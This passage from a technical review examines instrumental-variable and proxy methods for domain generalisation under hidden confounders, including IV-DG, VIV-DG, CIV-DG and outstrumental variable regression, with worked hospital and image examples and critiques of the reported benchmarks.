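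The boosted control function had the lower error of the two methods in the new region for three pairs of training and test regions: training on the north and testing on the south, training on the south-west and testing on the rest, and training on everything but the south-east and testing there. In the other pairs the two methods had similar errors, as they did on held-out data from the training regions.

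It is less clear that the gains came from handling a confounder. Gnecco and colleagues halved the learning rate for f, from 0.05 to 0.025, to prevent overfitting, but kept 0.05 for the least-squares trees. Slower learning alone might make a predictor generalise better. Location is also a doubtful instrument for house values, because being near the coast can raise a price without changing any of the seven inputs. Its effect on the inputs is unlikely to be linear, because high incomes cluster around a few cities.

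### Changes that the training domains did not show

The guarantee covers changes in Z and nothing else. In the example with two drugs, we can calculate what other changes would do to each predictor:

| New domain | Least squares | Causal function | Boosted control function |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean square of Z rises to 9 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the first dose rises, by 3 for every patient | 4.33 | 1 | 2.75 |
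| Variance of V₂ rises to 9 | 1.22 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Variance of V₁ (severity) rises to 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 1.25 |

In the third row, the new hospital changes the first dose but not the second. The difference between the doses then reflects policy as well as severity, but the boosted control function treats it all as severity. If the first dose changes by w, this function's risk is 0.5 + w²/4, so it does worse than the causal function once w exceeds about 1.4. The analyst cannot switch to the causal function, because the training data do not determine it. Determining it would require a training domain in which the two doses changed by different amounts.

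The main weakness of using hospital labels as the instrument is that they supply too few contrasts. Five training hospitals give only four, so with 100 features the method treats at least 96 directions in the inputs as fixed across hospitals, simply because there are too few hospitals to show otherwise. A sixth hospital will probably differ along some of them. A measured policy gives better grounds for assuming that the remaining directions stay fixed, provided that it affects the inputs in the same way everywhere and is the main thing that differs between hospitals.

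In the fourth and fifth rows, the distribution of the errors changes. If doctors prescribe the second drug more erratically, the difference between the doses predicts severity less well, and the boosted control function gives it too much weight. If severity varies more, the difference becomes more informative, and the boosted control function does much better than the causal function, though not as well as least squares.

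The model also requires that Z add a fixed amount to each input and leave its spread unchanged, which excludes yes-or-no treatments. Suppose hospitals differ only in how strongly their doctors respond to severity, as in the earlier model X = zH + N. The average dose is then the same everywhere, so step 1 of the algorithm finds no effect of Z. The method reduces to least squares, even though the confounding differs across hospitals.

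Finally, Z must be independent of U and V. This fails if a hospital admits sicker patients because of its location, and the residual from regressing X on Z then no longer isolates the confounder. A linear direct effect of Z on Y can be harmless, because f can absorb it whenever the projectability condition holds.

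## Instruments built from image data

Image collections seldom record a policy, a date or anything else that could serve as an instrument. Often the only candidate is the domain label. With four image styles, the label gives only three contrasts, while the input has thousands of pixels. Researchers in computer vision have therefore tried to build instruments from the images. IV-DG uses the images of one domain as the instrument for another, and VIV-DG extracts colour and texture from each image. For medical scans, CIV-DG keeps the hospital label as the instrument but requires it to be independent of the confounder only among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

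### IV-DG and the images of another domain

Yuan and colleagues take the recognition of animals as their example. An image depends on an invariant factor F, such as the animal's size and limbs, and on a domain-specific factor G, such as lighting and background. G also affects the label and nobody records it, so it is a hidden confounder. For two domains, the linear version of their causal graph is

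X₁ := φ₁F + α₁G₁ + noise

Y₁ := λX₁ + β₁G₁ + noise

X₂ := φ₂F + α₂G₂ + noise

where F, G₁ and G₂ are independent and the causal coefficient λ is the same in every domain.

In this graph, X₂ is a valid instrument for the first domain because it is correlated with X₁ through their shared F, does not enter the equation for Y₁, and is independent of G₁. Relevance requires only that the distribution of X₁ change with X₂, so it holds even though X₂ does not cause X₁.

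The linear method is two-stage least squares with X₂ as the instrument. Yuan and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to λ, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations. The proof has two parts:

1. The average product of X₂ with G₁, and with the noise in Y₁, goes to zero because these variables are independent and G₁ and the noise have mean 0.
2. The average product of X₁ and X₂ goes to φ₁ᵀE[FFᵀ]φ₂, which does not vanish because both domains contain F.

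For the second part, the theorem assumes that φᵀE[FFᵀ]φ is well away from zero within each domain. This is not quite enough, because the matrix that combines the two domains also has to be invertible. For example, if F has two independent components, and the images in one domain show only the first while those in the other show only the second, the assumption holds in both domains but X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated.

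A more restrictive requirement is that corresponding images in the two domains contain the same value of F, because the proof multiplies the first image of one domain by the first image of the other, the second by the second, and so on. A photograph and a sketch of the same dog would meet this requirement, as would scans of one tissue sample on two machines. Standard image collections do not meet it, because they contain photographs of some dogs and sketches of others.

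The linear simulation by Yuan and colleagues has the required pairs because they kept F the same in all domains. They generated eight training domains and a test domain, each with 20,000 observations. As the sample grew, the instrumental-variable estimate from two domains came closer to λ than a regression in one domain or the average of the regression coefficients from several domains. It also predicted better in the test domain. This supports the theorem, but the method for real images has to form its pairs another way.

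#### The algorithm for images

The image version has three steps:

1. Train a network g, which turns an image into features, and a linear classifier c on the pooled images from all training domains.
2. Choose one training domain as domain 1. For every other domain q, make a copy g_q of the network and train it until its features for domain q have the same distribution, within each class, as the features g produces for domain 1. The measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if two distributions are equal.
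3. Retrain the classifier c to predict the label of an image in domain 1 from the features of an image in domain q, using only pairs with the same label.

Writing ℓ for the classification loss, the third step minimises a weighted average over the other domains of

E[1(y_q = y₁) · ℓ(c(g_q(x_q)), y₁)],

where the factor 1(y_q = y₁) is 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not contain the matched observations their theorem needs. They argue that images with the same label can be used instead, because they share the invariant characteristics of their class. They illustrate this with a dataset in which one domain contains bright dogs and dark cats and the other contains dark dogs and bright cats. A network trained on either domain could rely on brightness. If the algorithm pairs a dark cat with a bright cat, the two images share a cat's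 shape but differ in brightness. Yuan and colleagues also appeal to the learning ability of deep networks and to their own experimental results.

#### What happens when pairs share a label

The difficulty is that the label is the outcome, and the confounder affects it. Yuan and colleagues do not calculate what this does to the two-stage estimate, but the running example makes it easy to do so. Let F take the place of A and G the place of H, so that in both domains

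X = F + G,  Y = X + G,

with F and G independent, normal and of variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1 and least squares gives 1.5. With X₂ as the instrument, the two-stage estimate is the covariance of X₂ and Y₁ divided by the covariance of X₂ and X₁. It depends on how the analyst pairs the observations:

| Paired observations share | Covariance of X₂ and Y₁ | Covariance of X₂ and X₁ | Two-stage estimate |
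|---|---|---|---|
| The same F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing (random pairs) | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| The same Y | 3 | 9/5 | 5/3 |

The first row is the theorem's case. In the second row the instrument is irrelevant.

For the last row, each observation in the first domain is paired with one drawn at random from those in the second domain with the same Y. This leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. Since Y = F + 2G, its variance is 5 and its covariance with X is 3, so the mean of X given Y is (3/5)Y. Given Y, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so their covariance is (3/5)² × 5 = 9/5 and the estimate is 3 ÷ (9/5) = 5/3. This is further from the causal coefficient than the least-squares estimate is.

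Pairing by label violates the independence condition. A high G₁ raises Y₁, the paired Y₂ is equally high, and a high Y₂ usually comes with a high X₂. X₂ is therefore correlated with G₁, the confounder in the other domain. Their covariance is 6/5, which accounts for the whole bias of 6/5 ÷ 9/5 = 2/3.

In general the estimate under label pairing is

Var(Y₁)/Cov(X₁, Y₁),

which is the least-squares slope divided by the squared correlation of X₁ and Y₁. The second domain does not appear in this formula, so the differences between domains contribute nothing. The formula also gives a biased answer when there is no confounder. If Y is X plus independent noise, with variances of 2 and 1, least squares correctly gives 1, but label pairing gives 1.5. With only two classes the formula holds without normality, because the mean of X given a two-valued Y is always a linear function of Y.

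The coefficient of 5/3 also predicts badly under large shifts. If the mean square of F rises to 25 in a new domain, this coefficient has a risk of 11.2, compared with 6.5 for least squares and 1 for the causal coefficient.

#### What the image algorithm computes

The image algorithm differs from two-stage least squares, so its result need not be 5/3. DeepIV's first stage learns the distribution of X for each value of the instrument. IV-DG's first stage instead makes two overall distributions equal within each class, which a network can do without learning which image in domain 1 corresponds to which image in domain q.

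The second-stage loss counts only pairs with y_q = y₁, so the classifier is trained to predict each image's own label. This is ordinary supervised training on the images of domain q, with some classes weighted more than others. If the first stage succeeds completely, the features of these images have the same distribution within each class as the features of domain 1. The classifier then learns what it would have learnt from domain 1 alone, apart from the class weights. In the running example, that would be the least-squares coefficient of 1.5.

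Likewise, in the dogs and cats example, if domain 1 contains the bright dogs and g still registers brightness, the classifier will continue to associate brightness with dogs. Changing g itself so that bright and dark cats have the same features would help, but the printed algorithm changes only g_q and c after pretraining. Even then, the method would be aligning features by class rather than using an instrument.

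Even perfectly matched pairs would give a biased estimate if the background is correlated with the invariant factor. Yuan and colleagues note, for example, that lambs probably appear in grassland. Suppose F and G have a correlation of 0.5 in both domains and are related across domains only through F. Observations that share F then give an estimate of 1.33. This is closer to the causal coefficient of 1 than the least-squares estimate, which is still 1.5, but it does not converge to 1 as the sample grows.

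#### Benchmark results

Yuan and colleagues tested IV-DG on PACS, a collection of images showing seven kinds of object in four styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, using ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each test style. DDAIG, the strongest earlier method on average, generates artificial training domains.

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Reported average |
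|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV-DG without the instrumental-variable step | 79.40 | 76.93 | 95.75 | 74.44 | 81.63 |
| IV-DG without pretraining | 81.95 | 77.55 | 96.64 | 75.65 | 82.95 |
| IRM | 82.5 | 79.0 | 96.7 | 74.4 | 82.9 |
| DDAIG | 84.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 83.1 |
| IV-DG | 83.36 | 78.76 | 96.87 | 78.68 | 84.42 |

The instrumental-variable step raised the average by 2.8 points, with the largest gain on sketches. The reported average for IRM is slightly too low, since its four accuracies average 83.15. On Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of everyday object, IV-DG averaged 64.23%, compared with 61.90% without the instrumental-variable step and 63.12% for RSC, the best competing method.

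These figures do not come from a strict test of domain generalisation, because Yuan and colleagues chose domain 1 and the weights of the other domains by accuracy on held-out images from the test domain. An analyst facing a new domain would not have those images. They found that these choices made little difference. With equal weights and the least favourable choice of domain 1 for each test style, their PACS results average 83.3%, which is still 1.6 points above the version without the instrumental-variable step but barely above IRM or DDAIG. The competing methods' accuracies come from earlier publications, so differences in training may also have affected the comparison.

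The additional step therefore seems to help, though the theorem does not explain why. Aligning features by class may have discouraged some shortcuts. The extra training may also have contributed, since the instrumental-variable step adds 20 passes through the data to the 20 used for pretraining.

In a second set of experiments, the method could use unlabelled images from the test domain. The researchers tested it on the dogs and cats and on 460,723 photographs of faces. In one face domain the women were under 30 and the men were 40 or older, and in the other the ages were reversed. IV-DG outperformed six domain-adaptation methods on both datasets. However, the algorithm above needs labels from both domains to form its pairs, and here the labels of one domain were withheld. The experiments must therefore have used a different pairing rule, so they are not direct evidence for that algorithm.

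Newer methods have reached much higher accuracy on PACS. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), who use language embeddings as the main source of domain invariance, report 98.5%. An 84.42% average from a small network is therefore informative only in comparison with other methods using similar networks.

### VIV-DG and the attributes of an image

Cao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Visual Instrumental Variable Learning for Confounding-Resistant Domain Generalization*, warn that predefined instruments can cause severe bias when they violate the instrument conditions. Their method, VIV-DG, instead learns instruments from the images. They regard shape and contour as causes of the label, and claim that attributes such as colour and texture often qualify as instruments for shape and contour.

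Training alternates between several phases:

1. Extract initial features to represent the causal factors, such as shape.
2. Learn a second representation to serve as the instrument, while enforcing the instrument conditions on it.
3. Use the instrument to train a predictor that is robust to confounding.
4. Refine the causal features and remove remaining bias from them.

Cao and colleagues evaluated VIV-DG on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, a collection of digits in different styles, holding out one domain at a time. They conclude that it generalises better than competing methods, but higher accuracy on these collections is weak evidence that colour and texture are valid instruments. The sketches in PACS, for example, have almost no colour, so any method that makes a network rely less on colour may do better on them.

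#### Do colour and texture meet the conditions?

Colour is a relevant instrument only if it is correlated with shape. Repainting a car does not change its shape, so any correlation must come from something that affects both, such as the kind of object. Bananas, for example, are both yellow and curved. But colour is then related to the label through the kind of object as well as through shape.

Another possibility is the picture's style, since cartoons tend to have flat colours and simplified outlines. Colour then stands in for style, much as the images of another domain stand in for F in IV-DG. This is valid if style is independent of the confounder. In image collections, however, a style often comes with its own backgrounds and mix of objects, which are the hidden influences the method is supposed to remove.

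Exclusion requires that colour and texture affect the label only through shape. This is plausible for telling a dog from a house but not for recognising a zebra. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* describes an image classifier that computes the three kinds of feature separately, and texture was its dominant feature for distinguishing zebras from other four-legged animals. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) proposes a causal graph in which texture, colour and shape are all causal variables that contribute to the classification. This conflicts with the graph of Cao and colleagues. If the 2025 graph is right, colour and texture should be among the classifier's inputs.

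Independence fails when a hidden influence affects both colour and label. Yuan and colleagues' images of dogs and cats are an extreme case, because whoever sorted the images made brightness depend on the animal. Brightness therefore cannot serve as an instrument for shape.

#### Why training cannot enforce the conditions

Cao and colleagues answer such objections by learning the instrument rather than fixing it, so that the learner can discard whatever part of colour or texture violates the conditions. The running example shows what the learner would need to know. Let X be shape, with X = A + H and Y = X + H as before, and suppose that the learner can extract any attribute of the form

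C = A + cH.

Only c = 0 gives a valid instrument, because any other value makes C depend on the confounder. The two-stage estimate is Cov(C, Y)/Cov(C, X) = (1 + 2c)/(1 + c).

| c | Correlation of C with X | Two-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In every row, the residual from the two-stage estimate is uncorrelated with C. With one instrument, a single coefficient can always be chosen to make this true, so the moment condition cannot be used to tell which attribute is valid.

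Two obvious training objectives would make the choice worse. Rewarding relevance favours c = 1, where C is the same as X and the estimate is the least-squares coefficient. Penalising any dependence between C and Y that remains given X, in an attempt to enforce exclusion, also favours c = 1, the only attribute in the family without such dependence. The valid instrument, c = 0, fails this test because X and C together determine H = X − C, and therefore Y. The correct exclusion condition also holds H fixed, which a learner cannot do without observing H.

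Using colour and texture as separate instruments would provide an over-identification test, since each gives its own estimate. The test would have little power if lighting or the choice of subject affected both attributes in similar ways. Finding a valid instrument requires outside information, such as a restriction on which image features the learner may use. Someone has to justify that restriction in advance, which brings back the problem Cao and colleagues set out to avoid.

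Random data augmentation meets the independence condition by design. For example, Akbar and colleagues change an image's hue at random, so the change is independent of the object, the light and the photographer, which all affect the photograph's original colour. However, random augmentation can show only which features have no effect.

### CIV-DG and hospitals within demographic groups

*CIV-DG* (Bai, Su and Nie, 2026) again uses the hospital as an instrument, this time for medical images. Different scanners and staining methods change how an image looks without affecting the disease. But hospitals also treat different patients, so Bai and colleagues assume only that the hospital is independent of the hidden confounder among patients with the same demographics, such as age and sex. Economists call this a conditional instrument.

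Their causal graph contains the hospital Z, the demographics D, the true clinical state R, the scanner's artefacts S, the image X, the diagnostic label Y and the hidden confounder U. Leaving out the independent noise in each assignment, it is

Z := g₁(D)

R := g₂(D, U)

S := g₃(Z)

X := g₄(R, S)

Y := g₅(R, D, U).

U might be unmeasured severity or a systematic bias in how doctors label images. The key assumption is that Z is independent of U given D.

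#### What the moment condition requires

Let e = Y − f(X, D) be the residual of a predictor that takes both the image and the demographics as inputs. Bai and colleagues require that, within a demographic group, the mean residual be the same at every hospital:

E[e | Z, D] = E[e | D].

In their graph Y depends only on R, D, U and noise, and none of these depends on Z once D is fixed. The label is therefore independent of the hospital given the demographics, and E[Y | Z, D] = E[Y | D]. Subtracting this from the condition leaves

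E[f(X, D) | Z, D] = E[f(X, D) | D].

The labels have dropped out. Within each demographic group, the condition asks only for the average prediction to be the same at every hospital.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. At one hospital 80% of the patients are older, and at another 20% are, so the overall rates are 34% and 16%. A network that is not given the patients' ages could learn to predict a higher risk for images with the first hospital's staining. Its predictions would then be too high at a new hospital that used the same stain but treated younger patients.

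Without conditioning on age, the moment condition would encourage this shortcut, because it would require average predictions to differ by 18 points between the hospitals, and a model could achieve that by recognising the stain. With conditioning, the average prediction for older patients must be the same at both hospitals, so the model cannot add 18 points for the stain.

However, a predictor that receives age gains less from learning the shortcut. In this graph, the hospital provides no information about the disease once age is known, although recognising the hospital's artefacts may still help to interpret the rest of the image. A comparison with ordinary training on both image and age would show how much the moment condition adds.

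Many predictors satisfy the condition, including one that ignores the image and predicts the average rate for each age group. The condition also detects only differences in average predictions. If a new scanner doubles the contrast of every image, predictions at that hospital may become much more extreme without their average changing.

#### The causal function in this graph

In most of the models considered so far, X affects Y and the instrument helps to estimate that effect. In CIV-DG's graph, the image does not affect the label, because both result from the patient's clinical state, which editing a scan would not change. The causal function of X is therefore constant within a demographic group and would be useless for diagnosis.

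An instrument that affected every feature of the image would lead to that constant function. Two-stage least squares, for example, would regress the label on average image features at each hospital and find no relation within a group. CIV-DG avoids this because artefacts do not affect all the features, and because an ordinary classification loss selects an accurate predictor among those that meet the condition. The boosted control function similarly uses the combinations of inputs that the instrument does not affect. Both methods use the instrument to identify which information to avoid, and they predict from the rest.

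The assumption that makes hospitals comparable is strong. Bai and colleagues note that specialist hospitals receive patients with complex or rare conditions. Age and sex do not fully capture such differences. If 60% of older patients have the disease at one hospital and 40% at another, the condition on the residual requires average predictions for these patients to differ by 20 percentage points, and the network could again use the stain to produce that difference.

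Exclusion may fail too. In the chest X-ray experiment, the instrument is the collection an image came from. If the collections label the same finding differently, the instrument affects Y directly.

#### The algorithm

CIV-DG adapts DeepGMM, the method in which a second network searches for violations of the moment condition. This second network, the critic, takes the hospital and the demographics as inputs and returns a vector of numbers. Each training step works as follows:

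1. Subtract from the critic's output its running average for the patient's demographic group, which leaves a centred vector v.
2. Multiply each patient's residual by v and average the products over the current batch of patients.
3. Train the critic to make the squared size of this average large, subject to limits on the critic's weights.
4. After five updates of the critic, train the predictor to reduce the classification loss plus λ times the same squared size.

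The condition allows residuals to differ between demographic groups, but without the centring in the first step, the critic could also use those differences. For the X-rays, Bai and colleagues defined the groups by sex and age quartile. They set λ = 1 after trying 0.1, 1 and 10. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they chose settings using only data from the training domains.

#### Results and the randomised control

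The first experiment tested tumour detection on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides from five hospitals. CIV-DG had an overall accuracy of 93.24% and an accuracy of 70.46% in the group where it did worst. The best competing method, DFR, had a worst-group accuracy of 69.85%. Bai and colleagues call this a clear improvement, but the difference of 0.61 points could easily be due to chance, because the reported variation over five runs is about one point for each method.

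The second experiment combined three large collections of chest X-rays, holding out one at a time. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a predictor ranks ill patients above healthy ones. CIV-DG had the highest AUC, 84.15%, followed by AdFair-CLIP, a method designed for fairness between patient groups, with 83.51%. CIV-DG also had the smallest differences in error rates between demographic groups.

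Bai and colleagues then removed parts of the method. All figures are percentages. Calibration error is the average gap between a predictor's confidence and its accuracy.

| Version | Worst-group accuracy, Camelyon17 | Calibration error, Camelyon17 | AUC, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.20 | 15.42 | 80.12 |
| Hospital as instrument, no conditioning | 63.54 | 11.82 | 81.43 |
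| Randomised control | 66.85 | 10.05 | 82.50 |
| Full method | 70.46 | 8.73 | 84.15 |

The full method gains 15.26 points in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, but the randomised control gains 11.65, so about three quarters of the improvement does not depend on correct information about hospitals and demographics. That share is 80% for calibration error and 59% for the X-rays. Bai and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as confirming that the gains come from causal guidance rather than from noise or a larger model. The comparison supports this only for the remaining 3.61 points, which are well outside the variation between runs.

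It is unclear what the control randomised, and neither possible reading gives a causal explanation for its success. Its name, "Random Z", suggests that Bai and colleagues shuffled the hospital labels, but their table lists the randomness under the conditioning variable, the demographic groups. Shuffled hospital labels would make the moment condition true for every predictor, so it could not favour one that ignores artefacts. Random demographic groups would make the condition equivalent to the version without conditioning, which scored 3.31 points lower than the control.

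A statistical side effect may explain part of it. With shuffled hospital labels, the average of the products in step 2 is zero in a very large sample but not in a batch of B patients. The expected value of its squared size is then

E[‖e‖²·‖v‖²]/B,

so the penalty encourages smaller squared residuals. This adds a form of squared-error loss to the classification loss, which may make the predictor less overconfident. How large this effect is depends on how strongly the limits in step 3 restrict the critic.

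The slides are also an odd test of conditioning, because the demographic variable is artificial. Bai and colleagues created a binary variable, D, and selected slides so that one value was common at two hospitals and the other at two different ones. They left the diagnostic labels unchanged. If D is unrelated to the tumours, it cannot confound the relation between hospital and label, so there is no reason to expect conditioning on it to improve results. The X-ray experiment used the patients' actual ages and sexes, and the full method's AUC was 1.65 points higher than the control's in that experiment.

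## When domains also change the outcome or the confounder

Hospitals often differ in ways that rule them out as instruments, even among patients of the same age and sex. One hospital may manage complications better, so severity affects survival less there, and another may admit sicker patients for unrecorded reasons. But these differences also carry information about the confounder, which several methods use.

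### When the confounder's effect on the outcome changes

Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, work with domains that change how the confounder affects Y, even if the distribution of X stays the same. Their method, OVR, assumes that X has the same linear effect β in every domain and that every value of X can occur in every domain. It has three steps:

1. In each domain e, estimate the mean outcome at each value of X, μ_e(x) = E[Y | X = x, e].
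2. Subtract the curve for one reference domain from the others. The causal part βx cancels, so the differences, called the contrast C(x), contain only confounding and constants.
3. Regress Y on X while holding the contrast and the domain fixed. To do this, subtract from X and Y their means given C(X) and the domain, and regress what is left of Y on what is left of X.

For example, suppose two hospitals each give a third of their patients dose 1 of a drug, a third dose 2 and a third dose 3. Each unit of the drug lowers a harm score Y by 1. Each unit of hidden severity raises Y by 1 at the first hospital and by 2 at the second.

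| Dose | Mean severity (hidden) | Mean Y, first hospital | Mean Y, second hospital | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Least squares gives slopes of 0.5 and 2, which wrongly suggest that the drug is harmful. Doses 1 and 2 have the same contrast, and comparing them gives the true effect of −1. Dose 3 has a different contrast, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

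The method relies on two conditions. The inclusion restriction requires the contrast to determine the confounding in the reference domain. Positivity requires X to keep varying in every direction among cases with the same contrast and domain. The analyst can check positivity in the data but not the inclusion restriction. For example, if another hidden variable raised Y by 0.5 at dose 2 in both hospitals, its effect would cancel out of the contrast, and the estimate would be −0.5.

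Schur and colleagues bound the resulting error by δ/√v, where δ² is the average variance of the reference confounding that remains once the contrast is known, and v is the smallest variance that remains in any direction of X. In the example with the extra hidden variable, δ² = 1/24 and v = 1/6, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the error.

The inclusion restriction holds, for instance, if one domain has no confounding, even if the analyst doesn't know which. South has no confounding because its doctors ignore severity, but OVR still cannot recover the effect of a single yes-or-no treatment from North and South. The contrast differs between treated and untreated patients, so anyone who knows its value also knows whether the patient received the drug, which violates positivity.

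### Why the running example defeats the method

Let Y = X + λH, with λ = 1 in one domain and λ = 2 in the other, and suppose A is unrecorded. If A and H are normal, the mean of H given X is X/2, so the two curves are 1.5x and 2x, and the contrast is 0.5x. The contrast determines X, so no variation in X remains in step 3. Adding inputs does not help in the linear Gaussian case, because the mean of H is then a linear combination of the inputs, and the contrast determines that combination.

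No other method could succeed with these data either, because a second model with a different causal coefficient, 1.5, gives X and Y the same joint distribution in both domains as the original model. The second model is Y = 1.5X + λH + U, where λ is 0 in one domain and 2 in the other, A has variance 1.5, and H and the independent normal noise U each have variance 0.5.

The assumption of normality makes this impossible. In *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) study a linear model with a single input. When only λ differs between two domains, they identify the causal coefficient as long as A, the part of X that does not come from the confounder, is not normal. Variances and covariances give the sum 2β + λ₁ + λ₂, which is 5 in both models above, and higher moments then separate β from λ₁ + λ₂.

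Kivva and colleagues also consider domains that change only the distribution of A or only that of H. In the running example, the change in E[XY] divided by the change in E[X²] is 1, the correct value, when only A's distribution changes, and 2 when only H's does. Higher moments can correct the second answer, but the analyst cannot tell from the data which case applies and is left with two candidates. If both distributions change, they prove that the coefficient cannot be identified from two domains.

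### Experiments with OVR

A small error in the estimated contrast can make step 3 fail again. For example, if the true contrast is zero everywhere but the estimate is 0.001x, the estimate determines X exactly. Schur and colleagues therefore estimate the contrast twice on separate data, average the two estimates, and add random noise whose size depends on how much they differ. In their simulations with 10,000 observations, the added noise reduced the error in the coefficients by about 21%.

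They compared this version with least squares, anchor regression and two other methods in six simulated settings. OVR had the lowest average error in all six once there were more than 2,000 observations, including three that did not enforce the inclusion restriction. In some settings the domains leave X unchanged, so anchor regression estimates the same coefficients as least squares in large samples.

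The test on real data used a video platform that chose some videos with its usual recommender and others at random. The methods estimated how six video attributes, such as length and age, relate to viewing time, and their estimates were compared with reference coefficients from a regression on separate, randomly chosen videos. The average distance from the reference coefficients was 0.019 for OVR, 0.095 for the closest competitor, 0.129 for least squares and 0.171 for anchor regression. One of the two training domains also consisted of randomly chosen videos, so a regression on that domain alone would have estimated the reference coefficients directly. The experiment shows that OVR can exploit an unconfounded domain without a label identifying it. The coefficients may not be causal, though, because unrecorded qualities of a video could affect both its attributes and its viewing time.

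### A correct coefficient can still predict badly

Schur and colleagues judge OVR by its coefficients, not its predictions. If domains keep changing the confounder's effect, the two can come apart. With Y = X + λH, the risk of bX is

(1 − b)²s + (1 + λ − b)²,

so the causal coefficient has a risk of λ². The table keeps s = 1, as in training.

| λ in the new domain | Least squares fitted at λ = 1 (b = 1.5) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) | Best b | Its risk |
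|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

If λ can be as large in one direction as in the other, the causal coefficient has the lowest worst-case risk. But if λ always lies between 1 and 3, then b = 2.5 has a worst-case risk of 4.5, half that of the causal coefficient. OVR supplies β, but the analyst still has to judge how the confounder will act in the new domain.

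### When the confounder's distribution changes

North and East hospitals differ only in their share of severely ill patients, so the relation between the drug and death is the same within each level of severity. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, use this stability to adjust a predictor to the new mix. In training they need one additional observed variable. It can be a proxy S, a noisy sign of the confounder, such as low blood pressure as a sign of severity. Alternatively, it can be a label for several training domains, only one of which needs outcomes. They assume that:

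- H takes a limited number of values, and a new domain changes only how common they are, without introducing new ones.
- S is independent of X given H.
- The distributions of S at the different values of H are linearly independent, so S has at least as many values as H.
- For each value of H, there is some input at which that value has a probability of at least η, where η is above 1/2.

The method works as follows:

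1. Train a network to predict S from X through a layer with one output for each value of H. This splits P(S | X) into P(S | H) and P(H | X).
2. Train a separate predictor of Y for each value of H, and average their outputs using P(H | X) as weights.
3. In the new domain, estimate from the unlabelled inputs how common each value of H has become. Multiply each weight by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

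Because of step 3, this is domain adaptation in the sense defined at the start, although the networks need no retraining.

Suppose the networks have learned the role of severity correctly at North, where half the patients are severely ill. At East, 32% of patients receive the drug. Since 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients get it, 20% of East's patients must be severely ill. For treated patients, the weights on severe and mild illness change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. Their predicted risk of death falls from 25% to 17.5%, which is the actual rate among East's treated patients. For untreated patients, it falls from 20% to the correct 16.5%.

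At South the correction changes nothing, because half the patients receive the drug there, as at North. The prediction for treated patients stays at 25%, although the actual rate is 17.5%. The method assumes that prescribing is fixed, but South changed it. The causal function, with a constant suited to North's patients, is right at South. At East, where the correction does better, the causal function's prediction for untreated patients is 11 points too high. An instrument helps the analyst remove the confounder's influence from the predictor, whereas Prashant and colleagues keep that influence and update it.

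The method can learn P(H | X) with an error of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is 0.33 at η = 0.8 and 0.01 at η = 0.99. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 when there are many informative inputs. But inputs that informative would usually reveal H in nearly every case, and P(Y | X) would then barely shift. The method is most useful when some inputs reveal H and others leave it uncertain.

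Different pairs of P(S | H) and P(H | X) can also fit the same data. To choose among them, the training objective penalises whichever distribution of S, across the values of H, is furthest from uniform. Even when η = 1, another pair can have the same penalty as the true pair, contrary to a theorem stating that the true pair's penalty is strictly lower than any other's. For example, a yes-or-no proxy S might be positive with probability 0.9 at one value of H and 0.4 at the other. Replacing 0.4 with 0.3 and adjusting P(H | X) to match fits the data equally well and leaves the penalty unchanged.

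#### Results on simulated and census data

In a simulation where H took three values, the most common value in the test domain was the rarest in training. The method reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training and 52.3% for V-REx. Without the penalty, it still reached 87.0%. With several domains instead of a proxy, it reached 81.1%, compared with 49.0% for the best competitor.

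The real data came from US census surveys. In the three tasks with a proxy, the researchers resampled the data so that a minority group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. In the other two, they changed the mix of states. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Hidden variable | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0 | 66.3 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
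| Public health cover | Age | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 80.9 |
| Long commute | State | 55.2 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 65.8 |
| Income | State | 80.5 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Same address as last year | State | 75.5 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 75.8 |

The gains on commuting and income are large, but those on employment and address are within the variation between runs. IRM and V-REx had access to the hidden variable in training but used no inputs from the test domain. Resampling guaranteed that only the mix of groups changed, and the proxies for health cover and commuting were artificial. The results therefore support the method when the data are constructed to satisfy its main assumption.

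### Proxies in the new domain

If the analyst can also observe the proxy in the new domain, there is no need to model the confounder. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, look for a "bridge function" m that satisfies

E[Y | X = x, e] = Σ_s m(s, x)·P(S = s | X = x, e)

in every training domain, and then apply it to the new one.

Suppose 90% of severe and 40% of mild patients arrive with low blood pressure. Among treated patients, the share with low blood pressure is 80% at North and 65% at South, and the death rates are 25% and 17.5%. The line through these two points is

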